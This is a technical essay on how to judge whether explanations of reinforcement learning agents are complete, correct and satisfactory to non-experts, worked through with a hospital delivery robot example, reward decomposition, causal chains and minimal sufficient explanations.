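# Judging whether explanations of reinforcement learning agents are complete and satisfactory to non-experts

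## What is being explained, to whom, and what "complete" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The learned behaviour is often stored in a neural network, and nobody can read the reasons for it directly. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to make this behaviour understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the field. Some of the methods are for engineers, and others are for people who merely share a building or a road with the machine. For this second audience, two questions are easily confused: whether an explanation contains all the reasons behind what the machine did, and whether the people who receive it feel that it does.

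### A robot that takes the long way

A nurse waiting for a parcel might expect a hospital delivery robot to take the short route past the top of a staircase. If the robot takes a long corridor instead and arrives later, it may still be working properly, because it learned in training to stay away from the stairs. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a similar case in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* and point out that even an optimal agent can confuse people when its best behaviour differs from what they expected.

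The robot is the agent. A state is the information it has at one moment, such as its position and its camera image. An action is a move it can make in that state, such as turning into the corridor or driving on towards the stairs. After each action, the agent arrives in a new state and receives a numerical reward. Suppose the robot's designers set a positive reward for delivering a parcel and negative rewards for falls, collisions with people and time spent on the way. The short way then risks negative rewards for falling on the stairs and for hitting people who stand on the landing beside them, while the corridor incurs a larger negative reward for time.

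The policy is the rule the agent has learned for choosing an action in each state. Many algorithms arrive at one by estimating Q-values. A Q-value is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here s is the state, a is the action, and r₁, r₂, r₃ are the rewards after each successive step. E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. At the junction, the robot has one Q-value for the corridor and one for the short way, and it takes the action with the higher value.

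### What the user might see

The nurse asks why the robot did not come past the stairs. The simplest answer compares the Q-values of the two routes and shows that the corridor's is higher. A saliency map shows where the agent "looks", in this case by highlighting the top step and the people on the landing in the camera image. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) describes two ways of making such a map. Some methods use the network's own attention mechanism, while others alter parts of the input and check which alterations change the output most.

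Reward bars come from reward decomposition, which splits the expected reward into named types. For each of the two routes, the nurse would see separate bars for delivery, falls, collisions and time. A causal sentence describes a chain of events: "Driving past the stairs brings the wheels close to the top step, and a small slip there can end in a fall."

These are all local explanations, which concern one decision. A global explanation covers the agent's behaviour as a whole. One example is the video summaries produced by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) uses for comparison. For the robot, a summary of typical behaviour might be a few clips from a week of deliveries, several of them at junctions near staircases. The nurse could infer from them that the robot generally avoids stairs, but would still have to guess why.

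The nurse's question also names an alternative, so it calls for a contrastive explanation, an account of why the agent did one thing and not the other. Alabdulkarim and colleagues note that requests for explanation often take this "why not" form. The contrast narrows what the explanation has to cover. If the parcel is equally sure to arrive by either route, the reward for delivery doesn't explain why the agent chose one over the other.

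### Why a sequence of choices is hard to explain

When a program labels a photograph, its task ends with the label, and an explanation can point to parts of the picture. The robot's turn into the corridor makes sense only in light of what might have happened later on the other route, such as a fall or a collision, because nothing of the kind has happened yet at the junction.

The Q-value takes account of those later events, but in a form that hides them. The update rule of Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows how:

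Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

After each step in training, the agent shifts its old estimate a little towards a new one, which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. The size of the shift is set by α. If the robot falls, the penalty lowers the Q-value of the last move before the fall. If every move near the top step carries some risk, the loss spreads back to the junction over repeated trips. Collisions on the landing lower the same Q-values in the same way. By the end of training, the short way has a single Q-value at the junction, and it is impossible to tell from that value how much of the loss came from falls and how much from people. Alabdulkarim and colleagues make this point about agents in general. An agent needs only the Q-value to act, and the experiences behind it can't be recovered once training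 is over.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, call the Q-value a bottleneck and prove that, in general, the events an agent expects cannot be recovered from it. In their counterexample, an agent goes up or down, then on either branch chooses between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1. With no discounting, both first moves have a Q-value of 2, so someone who sees only that value cannot tell which branch the agent expects to end up in.

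The theorem applies only where more than one policy is optimal, and only to explanations derived from the values after training. An engineer with a simulator can still run the policy forward from the junction to see what happens, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues use one to compare the agent's route with the user's. Yau and colleagues object that such a run may not match what the agent learned to predict, for instance because the training environment differed from the one it now works in. They instead have the agent build a second record during training of how often it predicts it will visit each later state and action. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and action and adding up the results gives the Q-value. They prove this for agents that store their values in a table, but it holds only approximately for neural networks.

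Saliency maps do not fill the gap. Yau and colleagues observe that such explanations highlight what in the present scene drives the action, but leave out what the agent expects the action to achieve. A highlighted staircase is equally consistent with a robot that avoids falls and one that uses the staircase as a landmark for finding the corridor.

### Who the explanation is for

Here, an end user is a person who lives or works with the agent, has no training in AI and cannot change its program. *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, a thesis on explanations for such people, similarly defines non-experts as people who have no education in machine learning but use a system's predictions in their own tasks. The nurse is a non-expert by these definitions, even though he or she may know the building far better than the robot's programmers do.

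Developers and non-experts want different things from an explanation. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) write in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* that developers of generative AI look for information that helps them understand, debug and improve a model, while non-technical users may want to know whether they can trust an output enough to use it. They can also act on different things. A developer who finds an odd Q-value at the robot's junction can retrain the agent, but the nurse cannot. Alabdulkarim and colleagues concede that a higher expected value for the detour would be a correct explanation, but one a user could hardly act on. Someone who learns that the stairs are the problem can block them off. Persiani and Hellström make a similar distinction for explanations based on input features, which may suit an expert who inspects the agent offline but fail a user who knows nothing about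 the model and reasons by common sense on the spot.

Standards bodies have begun to write this difference down. *IEEE P7001* presents a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, which sets separate levels of transparency for five groups: users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. Its definition of transparency, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), requires information that is honest, "relevant to the causes of some action" and meaningful to the person who receives it. An explanation could meet that definition and still be incomplete, because information can be relevant to the causes without covering all of them.

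### Complete, correct, and complete in the user's eyes

The usual vocabulary for this comes from *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), which studied explanations of a music recommender and borrowed the terms "soundness" and "completeness" from formal logic. A logical system is sound if every statement it can produce is true, and complete if it can produce every true statement. For explanations, soundness ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which each part of the explanation truthfully describes the system, and completeness ("the whole truth") is the extent to which the explanation describes all of the system. A designer gives up soundness by explaining the recommender through a simpler model than the one it runs on, and completeness by describing only part of its reasoning. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta,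 Trienes and colleagues, 2022) keeps both concepts but calls soundness "correctness".

Taken literally, a complete explanation of a neural network would include every parameter and operation, which is more than a nurse would want. Nauta and colleagues therefore say that completeness must be balanced against compactness. Completeness also needs a boundary, so content completeness is defined as the degree to which an explanation covers a stated list of the reasons behind a choice. For the detour, the list consists of the risk of a fall at the stairs, the risk of a collision on the landing, and the extra time in the corridor, which counted against the detour. How to obtain such a list and how to check an explanation against it formally are separate problems.

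Perceived completeness is how complete users say the explanation is, usually on a rating scale. Both kinds of completeness can part company with correctness, and with each other:

| Explanation of the detour | All reasons on the list? | All reasons true? | The nurse's likely impression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The short way passes the stairs, where the robot could fall." | No, the people and the time are missing | Yes | Complete; the stairs are in plain view |
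| "The short way risks a fall at the stairs and a collision on the landing. The corridor takes longer, but the risks weigh more." | Yes | Yes | Perhaps incomplete: why not just slow down near the stairs? |
| "The short way risks a fall and a collision, and its floor is slippery. The corridor takes longer." | Yes | No, the floor played no part in the choice | Complete |
| "A cleaner has closed the short way." | No | No | Complete |
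| "The robot expects more reward from the corridor." | No, it names none of them | Yes | Incomplete |

The last column is guesswork, and a different nurse might react differently. But the guesses have a fairly solid basis, because the nurse has never seen the list. A user can notice when an explanation leaves their own question unanswered, as with slowing down near the stairs, but not when it omits a reason they never thought of.

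A nurse who hears only about the stairs may conclude that a gate across the top step will bring the robot back to the shorter route. But if the people on the landing are enough reason for the detour, the robot will keep using the corridor even with the gate. Everything in the explanation was true, but the nurse inferred something false from it. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) addresses this type of misreading, in which users infer incorrect information that the explanation does not explicitly convey.

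Correctness is no easier for users to judge. The explanation in the table about the closed passage sounds reasonable even though it is false. Some methods are open to this failure by design. In rationale generation, which Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe, a model trained on human explanations produces what a person might say in the agent's place, with no guarantee that it matches the agent's own reasons. A true explanation can also sound wrong. If the robot had accidentally learned during training to avoid a blue door on the short way, "The robot avoids the blue door" would be true but would strike the nurse as nonsense. Nauta and colleagues call plausibility to users "coherence" and warn against conflating it with correctness. An explanation that looks wrong may come from a faulty explanation method or may faithfully describe a faulty agent, and users cannot tell which from the explanation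 alone.

Confusingly, some papers also call an explanation "complete" when it stands alone, without a contrast. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of work from philosophy and the social sciences, reports the philosopher Lipton's argument that contrastive explanations are generally easier to derive than "complete" explanations of a plain fact. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, apply this sense to whole policies. Their complete explanation is a readable function, in practice a decision tree, that returns the agent's action for every state. Their contrastive version returns the action only where it differs from a policy the user already knows, and otherwise refers the user to that policy.

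A tree of the first kind would give the delivery robot's turn at every junction in the hospital. It would be complete in Narayanan and colleagues' sense, but it could still omit all three reasons for the detour. A contrastive answer to the nurse, however, can have full content completeness if it covers every item on the list that distinguishes the corridor from the short route.

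## Checking that every reason behind a choice appears

Content completeness is relative to a stated list of reasons, so an explanation that covers every reason on one list can omit many on another. Any check therefore starts with getting the list.

Researchers have drawn up such lists in three ways. Some follow the chain of causes from an action to the rewards it leads to, some split the agent's expected reward into types, and some collect the points at which a user's proposed plan would fail. All three allow an exact check, but a person decides in advance what kinds of thing the list can contain.

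### Following the causal chain

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, take their list from a causal graph. Their agent plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, raise an army and try to destroy the opponent's. The agent has four actions, and nine variables describe its situation, such as the number of supply depots it owns. An arrow between two variables means that one influences the other, and each arrow is labelled with the action under which the influence holds. The researchers call this graph an action influence model. The variables with no arrows leading out of them represent reward, in this case the numbers of units and buildings destroyed.

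They use this graph to define a "complete explanan". An explanan is the reason an explanation gives, the Q in "I did P because of Q". It is complete if it contains the variable that the action changes directly, the reward variables at the end of the chain, and every variable in between, each with its current value. An algorithm collects these variables by starting at the action and following every path through the graph until it reaches a reward.

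In their worked example, the agent builds a supply depot at a moment when it has one depot and 22 army units and has destroyed ten units and seven buildings. The complete explanan is the chain

supply depots (1) → army units (22) → destroyed units (10) and destroyed buildings (7)

Anyone can now check whether an explanation of this action includes all four variables. The sentence a user would read fails this check. When asked why the agent did not build barracks, the system replies that a supply depot is more desirable because the goal is to have more destroyed units and buildings. This answer omits the army, which connects the depots to the destruction, because the method shortens its answers to what differs between the two actions. Madumal and colleagues call such shortened answers "minimally complete", so readers who meet the word "complete" in this literature should check whether it refers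 to the full chain or a selection from it.

The more serious limit is that the researchers draw the graph by hand. During training, the system uses regression to fit an equation to each influence, which estimates how strong the influence is but can't add missing arrows. Madumal and colleagues argue that people can write down causal directions fairly easily and test them against data, but they also acknowledge that needing a causal model in advance is a weakness. If an engineer draws a graph for the delivery robot with one path from the route through the top step to falls and another from the route to travel time, but forgets the people on the landing, an explanation that mentions the stairs and the time would pass as complete because the check only covers reasons in the graph.

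Later methods learn the arrows from data. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) describes a program that records what happens as the agent acts and tests each pair of variables. If a variable's next value still depends on another variable once all the others are known, the program draws an arrow between them. It then simulates the agent's most likely future for a fixed number of steps and reports every path that leads to a reward. Nobody has to draw the graph by hand, but the program still leaves out events after the last simulated step and influences whose weight falls below a chosen threshold. The weight measures how much one variable depends on another, not how much reward is at stake, so the program could omit a weak influence on an event that loses a lot of reward. The user also has to define the reward variables at which the paths end.

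*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) estimates the effect of each variable on every other and draws an arrow only if the middle 95% of the estimates lie entirely above or entirely below zero. A missing arrow may therefore mean that there was too little data to tell whether an effect exists. Experts choose the variables, which for the strategy game MicroRTS were the number of units of each type on each side. The estimates also depend on the assumption that the chosen variables include all the relevant ones, which is what a check for completeness would need to establish.

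### Splitting the expected reward

Where the designers know the reward function, they can get a list without any causal graph. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use reward decomposition, the method behind the nurse's reward bars. Since the total reward is the sum of its types, the Q-value is a sum too:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The sum runs over the reward types c, and Q_c(s, a) is the part of the Q-value that comes from type c. To explain why the agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, one subtracts type by type:

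Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for the action the agent took, and a negative one is a reason against it. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the full set a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart with one bar per reason. The differences add up to the gap between the two Q-values, so the list accounts for the agent's entire preference.

Suppose the hospital retrains the delivery robot with five reward types in place of the original ones. On-time delivery now pays only if the parcel arrives before its deadline. The corridor still takes longer on a quiet day, but people on the landing sometimes hold the robot up so long that it misses the deadline altogether. At the junction, the values for the corridor minus those for the short way might look like this:

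| Reward type | Difference | What lies behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-time delivery | +6 | People on the landing cause long delays |
| Stairs avoided | +4 | The short way passes the top step |
| Floor bonus | +1 | The corridor has the smooth floor on which the designers want robots to drive |
| Battery | −6.5 | The corridor is longer |
| Noise | −0.5 | The corridor passes patients' rooms |
| **Total** | **+4** | |

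The robot takes the corridor because the advantages total 11 and the drawbacks total 7. An explanation that gives all five differences is complete with respect to reward types.

A designer who knows the building could fill in the last column of the table, but the decomposition can't, because the agent's values contain only the numbers. The nurse would learn that on-time delivery favoured the corridor by 6, but not whether this was because the robot had detected people on the landing. It might instead have learned to expect delays wherever its camera picks up a handrail. Listing what the agent perceived takes a different method, such as SVERL-P. *BXRL* (2026) describes how it uses Shapley values (a way of dividing a joint result fairly among its contributors) to credit each feature of the state with a share of the agent's performance. This list would also be incomplete, because a feature can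 matter a great deal to the robot's overall performance without showing what the robot expected to gain at this junction.

The number of reward types in a list also depends on how finely the designers divide the reward. One of Juozapaitis and colleagues' test cases is Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down safely. Its standard reward has five natural parts: a crash penalty, a landing bonus, two fuel costs, and a "shaping" reward that guides the agent during training. The researchers split the shaping reward into four types, including speed and distance from the landing pad, for a total of eight. They then found that these shaping rewards governed almost all of the agent's decisions, even close to the ground, where they had expected the risk of a crash to matter most. An explanation using the original five types would have been just as complete, but it would have grouped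 the main reasons together under "shaping".

An explanation can also list every type of reward and still give wrong values for them. An older method, HRA, trains each component separately, as if that type of reward alone decided all the agent's later moves. For the delivery robot, the battery value would be that of a robot heading straight for its charger, and the delivery value that of a robot heading for the ward, although no single trip could earn both. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this effect in a small grid world with cliffs, monsters, gold and treasure. An HRA agent directly below the treasure kept driving into a wall instead of collecting it. The agent's values showed that it did this because it expected extra gold from every move that did not end the game. The explanation included all four reward types, but the value for gold was wrong.

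Their remedy is to choose the next action by the summed values and update every component for that same action. They proved that this leads to the correct component values when the agent stores its values in a table. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, so for these they measured the error. In the grid world, which is small enough to solve exactly, the learned components ended up close to the true ones, while HRA's stayed far off. In larger environments the true values are unknown, but some errors can still be detected. For instance, a reward type that consists only of penalties can't have a positive expected value, and when the researchers found such a value in Lunar Lander, they traced it to a fault in how the network was trained. Checking that the bars add up to the Q-value would not have exposed HRA's errors, because HRA calculates its Q-value by adding up the components.

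### Finding every failure in a proposed plan

The nurse might also ask about more than one decision, such as why the robot doesn't take the blood samples to the laboratory first and then bring the parcel past the stairs. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, answer such questions for teams of robots. The user proposes a plan, which says which robots should complete which tasks in what order. A plan is feasible if the trained robots would carry it out in at least one possible run. For explanations of why a plan is not feasible, Boggess and colleagues give the clearest definitions of correctness and completeness in this literature. An explanation is correct if it identifies the causes of one or more failures in the plan, and complete if it identifies the causes of all of them.

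To find the failures, the method first builds a simplified model of the robots' behaviour by running the trained robots many times and recording only which robot has completed which task at each point. A model checker, a program that searches the model exhaustively, then looks for a run that fits the user's plan. If there is none, the method samples more runs, starting from the points that fit the plan best, and searches again. It begins to explain only if this search also fails.

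In their example, the user wants robots I and II to remove an obstacle, then robot I to rescue a victim alone, and then robots II and III to fight a fire. The method works through the plan in a loop:

1. It looks for the point at which the plan breaks down. No run in the model starts with the obstacle, so this is the first failure.
2. It compares the states in which robots have just removed the obstacle with all other states and reduces the difference to a short logical formula. According to the formula, robots II and III have already fought the fire by then. The user reads that the robots must fight the fire before they remove the obstacle.
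3. It repairs the plan by moving the fire to the front.
4. It checks the repaired plan, which now gets as far as the victim and fails again. In the model, robot I rescues the victim only together with robot III. The user reads that robot I needs robot III's help, and the method adds robot III to the task.

The model contains a run that fits this version, so the loop ends with two explanations for two failures. Boggess and colleagues prove that the loop always ends, because a finite plan has finitely many failures and each round removes one. The result is then complete by their definition.

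The method explains every failure, but not every possible reason for each one. The formula in the second step can contain several alternatives, each describing a different set of conditions under which robots complete the task. The method picks the alternative closest to the user's plan and discards the rest. If robots I and III could also clear the obstacle without any fire-fighting, the user might never learn this. The choice can also affect which failures the method finds later, because it looks for the next one in the repaired plan.

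If no sampled run completes a task, the method reports this to the user, deletes the task from the plan and continues. This failure counts as explained in the proof, although the report gives hardly any reason for it.

The guarantee also depends on the samples. Boggess and colleagues say that with enough of them they can call a plan infeasible "with high probability", but the formal statement of their result omits this qualification. In their experiments, the extra sampling consisted of ten runs of at most 50 steps each. If robot I sometimes rescues the victim alone but never did so in a sampled run, the explanation that it needs help is false. A verdict that a plan is feasible also seems less reliable than the proof suggests. Because the model records completed tasks and ignores details such as where the robots are standing, a path through it may join pieces of different runs that the robots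 could never perform in a single run. The user would then hear that the plan works and get no explanation.

The explanations also use "cannot" for what the robots don't do under their learned policy, which assumes that they are unable to do it. The robots may be able to remove the obstacle first but never have learned to.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng use "complete" differently in a later paper, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). They use a Hasse diagram to summarise what a team of robots did. Arrows run from earlier tasks to later ones, and tasks without a known order stand side by side. The diagram is complete if, for every robot, some path through it contains that robot's full sequence of tasks. They prove that their algorithm always produces a complete diagram of a single run. A complete diagram of a day's deliveries would show that a robot went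 to the pharmacy, then the laboratory, then the ward, but it need not give any reason for that order or for the route between them. The guarantee also does not extend to the policy as a whole. In their largest search-and-rescue setting, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams.

### Signs that the list itself is too short

None of these checks can reveal a reason that is missing from the list. One indirect test is whether the listed reasons are enough to predict what the agent does. Madumal and colleagues ran this test on their causal models, without users. With linear regression, the models correctly predicted the agent's next action 94.7% of the time in StarCraft, but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements the method does not handle well.

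A poor score can signal a missing reason, though it can also have other causes. Even a good score doesn't rule out a missing reason. If people gather only on the landing beside the stairs, a model that includes only the stairs will predict the delivery robot's route as well as one that includes both the stairs and the people. The two models' predictions will differ only once someone puts a gate across the top step.

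Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, offer a similar test for explanations in the form of rules. Inductive logic programming learns if-then rules from examples, in this case records of what an agent observed and what it did next. According to one such rule, a warehouse robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf ready for delivery is at most one cell to the north. The "activation rate" is the share of the agent's actions that the rules reproduce when given the same observations. For two robots in the warehouse, this rate rose from around 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%, so even at best the rules failed to account for about seven in ten of the robots' actions.

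This figure helps in judging a claim of completeness because it can reveal a large gap even when nobody knows what is missing. It doesn't identify the missing reasons, and some of the gap may have a different cause. Veronese and colleagues point out that movements are hard to capture in rules because robots can often replace one with others, such as a right turn with three left turns. The rules did much better on loading a shelf, an action with only one purpose.

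The activation rate also fails to detect rules that are too broad. It measures how often the rules produce an action when the agent took it, but not how often they produce that action when the agent did something else. A rule to always move forward would therefore score 100% for moving forward. The learning procedure discourages such rules, because each example also specifies which actions the agent did not take.

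Veronese and colleagues' second measure, "feature coverage", is the share of all the conditions in the rules that mention a particular feature, such as the position of a shelf. It is further from content completeness than its name suggests, because it only compares features that already appear in the rules. If the rules left out a feature that influenced the agent's choices, the shares of the others would still add up to 100%. Both measures also depend on features that people define beforehand, and the researchers did not test either measure with users.

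### Counting what an explanation covers

Once there is a list of reasons, the simplest check is to measure how much of it appears in the explanation. The following illustration, which is not a published metric, uses the robot's five reward differences to calculate how many reasons an explanation names and their total weight. Each reason's weight is the size of its reward difference, ignoring the sign, so the whole list weighs 6 + 4 + 1 + 6.5 + 0.5 = 18.

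"The robot avoided the stairs" names one of the five reasons and covers 4 of the 18 units, or 22%. The count has to ignore signs because the robot's overall preference for the corridor is +4 and the figure for the stairs is also +4, so a count with signs would make it look as if the stairs explained everything. The other four reasons include larger amounts for and against the corridor, which cancel out, and the nurse hasn't been told about them.

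| The explanation names | Reasons covered | Weight covered | Reasons given that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stairs | 1 of 5 | 4 of 18 (22%) | 1 of 1 |
| Stairs and a weak radio signal | 1 of 5 | 4 of 18 (22%) | 1 of 2 |
| Delivery and battery | 2 of 5 | 12.5 of 18 (69%) | 2 of 2 |
| Delivery, stairs and floor | 3 of 5 | 11 of 18 (61%) | 3 of 3 |
| All five | 5 of 5 | 18 of 18 (100%) | 5 of 5 |
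| All five and a weak radio signal | 5 of 5 | 18 of 18 (100%) | 5 of 6 |

Explanations can rank differently by the number of reasons they cover than by the total weight of those reasons. An explanation that gives the corridor's three advantages covers more reasons than one that gives delivery and battery, but less weight, because it leaves out the reason with the largest weight. Whether an explanation may leave out a reason that counted against the choice is a separate question about selection.

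Counting the reasons in an explanation requires a rule for what counts as naming one. "The corridor saves battery" mentions the right reward type but gets its direction wrong, so it should count as a false reason, not as coverage. "The corridor was safer" might or might not count as mentioning the stairs. Two people who apply the same rules to the same explanations should get the same counts, which is worth checking.

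The result also depends on the list of reward types. If the designers had split on-time delivery into +8 for medicines and −2 for meals, the robot's behaviour and total preference would be the same, but an explanation that named only the stairs would now cover one reason in six and 4 units of 22. Coverage is therefore not comparable between studies that drew up their lists differently. Coverage of plans can be calculated in the same way, by counting failures instead of reward types. In the search-and-rescue example, an explanation that stopped at the obstacle would cover one failure of two. Users can't calculate this themselves, and Boggess and colleagues note that the participants in their study did not know how many failures a plan contained.

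The second row of the table shows why coverage is not enough. Suppose the robot tells the nurse that it avoided the stairs and that its radio signal is weak on the landing, when the signal played no part in the choice. Coverage stays at one reason in five and 4 units of 18, because the stairs are on the list of actual reasons and the signal is not. But only one of the two reasons given is correct. An explanation could even reach full coverage by listing everything a robot might care about, so evaluators should report the number of false reasons alongside coverage.

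Hedged reasons are harder to score. In their 2026 paper, Boggess and colleagues also generate explanations of when robots perform a task that separate the conditions that must hold from those that only "may" have to. For a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the method returned 153 conditions that may have to hold and none that must. Such a list leaves out very little, and none of its entries is strictly false, but a reader could not tell from it which conditions the robots depend on.

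## Deciding which reasons to leave out

A list of all five reward differences would explain the robot's detour completely, but it is a lot to read about one turn into a corridor. Other agents have longer lists, such as a Dota 2 agent with more than ten types of reward that Juozapaitis and colleagues mention. They warn that a full set of differences can overwhelm the user. A designer who wants shorter explanations needs a rule for choosing which reasons to drop. The published rules mostly keep the reasons that account for the agent's choice, but it is less certain that those reasons are enough for the user.

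### Complete but not overwhelming

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) sets out principles for explaining machine learning to people with no training in it. Three concern an explanation's content: be sound, be complete, but don't overwhelm. The last two conflict. If a model uses 10,000 features, an explanation that shows only the ten most important for each prediction is short enough to read but incomplete.

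Their own program, EluciDebug, avoids the conflict by simplifying the system instead of the explanation. It sorts messages about hockey and baseball into folders according to the words they contain. The researchers had found that using up to 50 words made it no more accurate than using ten, so they started it with the ten most informative words and let users see all of them. A hospital could similarly retrain its robot without the floor bonus and the noise penalty. Three reasons would then make a complete explanation, but the robot would no longer take account of noise near patients' rooms.

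Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience took part in a test of EluciDebug. Forty used it with its explanations and its tools for correcting the program, and 37 used a version without either. The first group averaged 15.8 out of 24 on a test about how the program worked, against 10.4 for the second, and there was no evidence that they found the task more work. So a fairly complete explanation doesn't have to be a burden. But the experiment compared having both features with having neither, so it can't show whether leaving out some of the reasons would have helped or hurt.

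An earlier study by Kulesza and colleagues, the 2013 one on music recommendations, did vary how much the explanations contained. Each of its 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight songs that a program had chosen for them. They had paper sheets explaining the choices, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the program had recommended it. The program found artists through listeners with similar tastes and then picked songs with a set of 100 decision trees. The researchers divided the participants into four groups:

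| Soundness | Completeness | Reasoning shown for each song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | A sample of the real decision trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | One simplified tree | 10 | No |
| High | Low | A sample of the real decision trees | 5 | No |
| Low | High | A tree with a single feature | 15 | Yes |

Participants gained points for correct statements about the program and lost points for incorrect ones, and the researchers converted the totals to a scale from 0 to 10. The group with the fullest explanations had three of the top four scores, while most of the group with medium explanations scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best. People in both high-completeness groups also thought the explanations were more worth the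 effort than the other groups did. Not every addition helped, though. Three groups also saw how confident the program was in each choice, but only two people mentioned it.

This study is the main evidence that non-experts can cope with a full explanation, but it is weak evidence. It did not involve reinforcement learning, and each group had only four or five people. The medium group's explanations were also less sound than the best group's, so missing content may not be the reason the medium group scored poorly. "Complete" mostly meant describing more of how the program works, which is different from listing more reasons for a single choice. Even the fullest sheets showed only a few of the 100 trees behind each song.

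The study also suggests that users are poor at noticing omissions. Participants rated separately, on a 21-point scale, whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included all the important information, and the two ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average. The group given sound but incomplete explanations rated them slightly more sound than complete, but so did the group given complete but unsound ones. Every participant's sheets included a full list of the song features the program could use, yet every participant at some point assumed it had information it didn't, such as the singer's tone of voice.

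Explanations of reinforcement learning may still overload people. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) applied the same principles to a game-playing agent and found that combining saliency maps with reward bars placed a disproportionately high mental load on participants.

### Cutting the middle of the causal chain

Madumal and colleagues also worry that explaining every step between an action and its rewards would overwhelm people. Their "minimally complete explanation" keeps only the variable that the action changes directly, the reward variables at the end of the chain, and the variables immediately before the rewards. They base this on social psychology research by McClure and Hilton, who found that people's goals matter most in explaining their actions. The reward variables represent the agent's goal, and the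 variable that the action changes directly gives the immediate reason for the action.

In the StarCraft example, this rule drops nothing. The army comes immediately before the rewards, so the minimally complete explanation is the same as the complete one. A separate step, which cuts whatever the two actions have in common, removed the army from the answer about the barracks.

A longer chain shows what dropping the middle can cost. Suppose the robot's causal graph contains this path:

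distance to the top step → wheel grip → balance → falls

The minimally complete explanation would mention the distance, the balance and the falls, but not the grip. This omission is sensible for many purposes, but a nurse who could put down an anti-slip mat would find the grip the most useful part.

The rule also shortens chains without reducing their number. An explanation of an action that affects five kinds of reward must still report all five, even if one hardly matters to the agent. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that other rules are possible, such as one based on what the user already knows, but their method assumes that nothing is known about the user.

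### The smallest set that justifies the choice

Juozapaitis and colleagues select by size instead of position. Their "minimal sufficient explanation" is meant to be shorter than the full list while still proving that the agent preferred one action to the other. It has two parts, a set of advantages (MSX⁺) and a set of drawbacks (MSX⁻). With Δ_c as the difference for reward type c, the definitions are:

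d = Σ |Δ_c| over all types where Δ_c is negative

MSX⁺ = the smallest set of types for which Σ Δ_c > d

v = (Σ Δ_c over MSX⁺) − (the smallest Δ_c in MSX⁺)

MSX⁻ = the smallest set of types for which Σ (−Δ_c) > v

If several sets are equally small, the one with the larger total wins. The robot's differences in favour of the corridor were +6 for on-time delivery, +4 for the stairs, +1 for the floor, −6.5 for battery and −0.5 for noise. The calculation then goes as follows:

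1. The drawbacks total d = 6.5 + 0.5 = 7.
2. Delivery is the largest advantage, but 6 is less than 7. Adding the floor brings the total to exactly 7, which still isn't more than the drawbacks. Delivery and the stairs make 10, so these two form MSX⁺.
3. Without the stairs, the smaller of the two, v = 10 − 4 = 6 remains.
4. Battery alone, at 6.5, exceeds 6, so it is the only member of MSX⁻.

The nurse might well ask next why the stairs are mentioned if avoiding delays was worth so much. The second set answers this: without the risk at the stairs, the case for the corridor would have been too weak to outweigh the extra battery use. The nurse might read: "The corridor avoids delays on the landing and the risk at the stairs. Together these outweigh the extra battery it uses." This explanation gives three of the five reasons and covers 16.5 of the 18 units of weight, or 92%.

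How much shorter the explanation gets depends on the sizes of the advantages and drawbacks. If the advantages only just outweigh the drawbacks, the agent may have to give every reason. If the corridor is better in every respect, Juozapaitis and colleagues state that both sets are empty. But under their formula at least one advantage would have to appear, because the listed advantages must add up to more than zero and an empty set adds up to zero. That seems better for non-experts, since a nurse who asks for the reason should get one even when the choice was easy.

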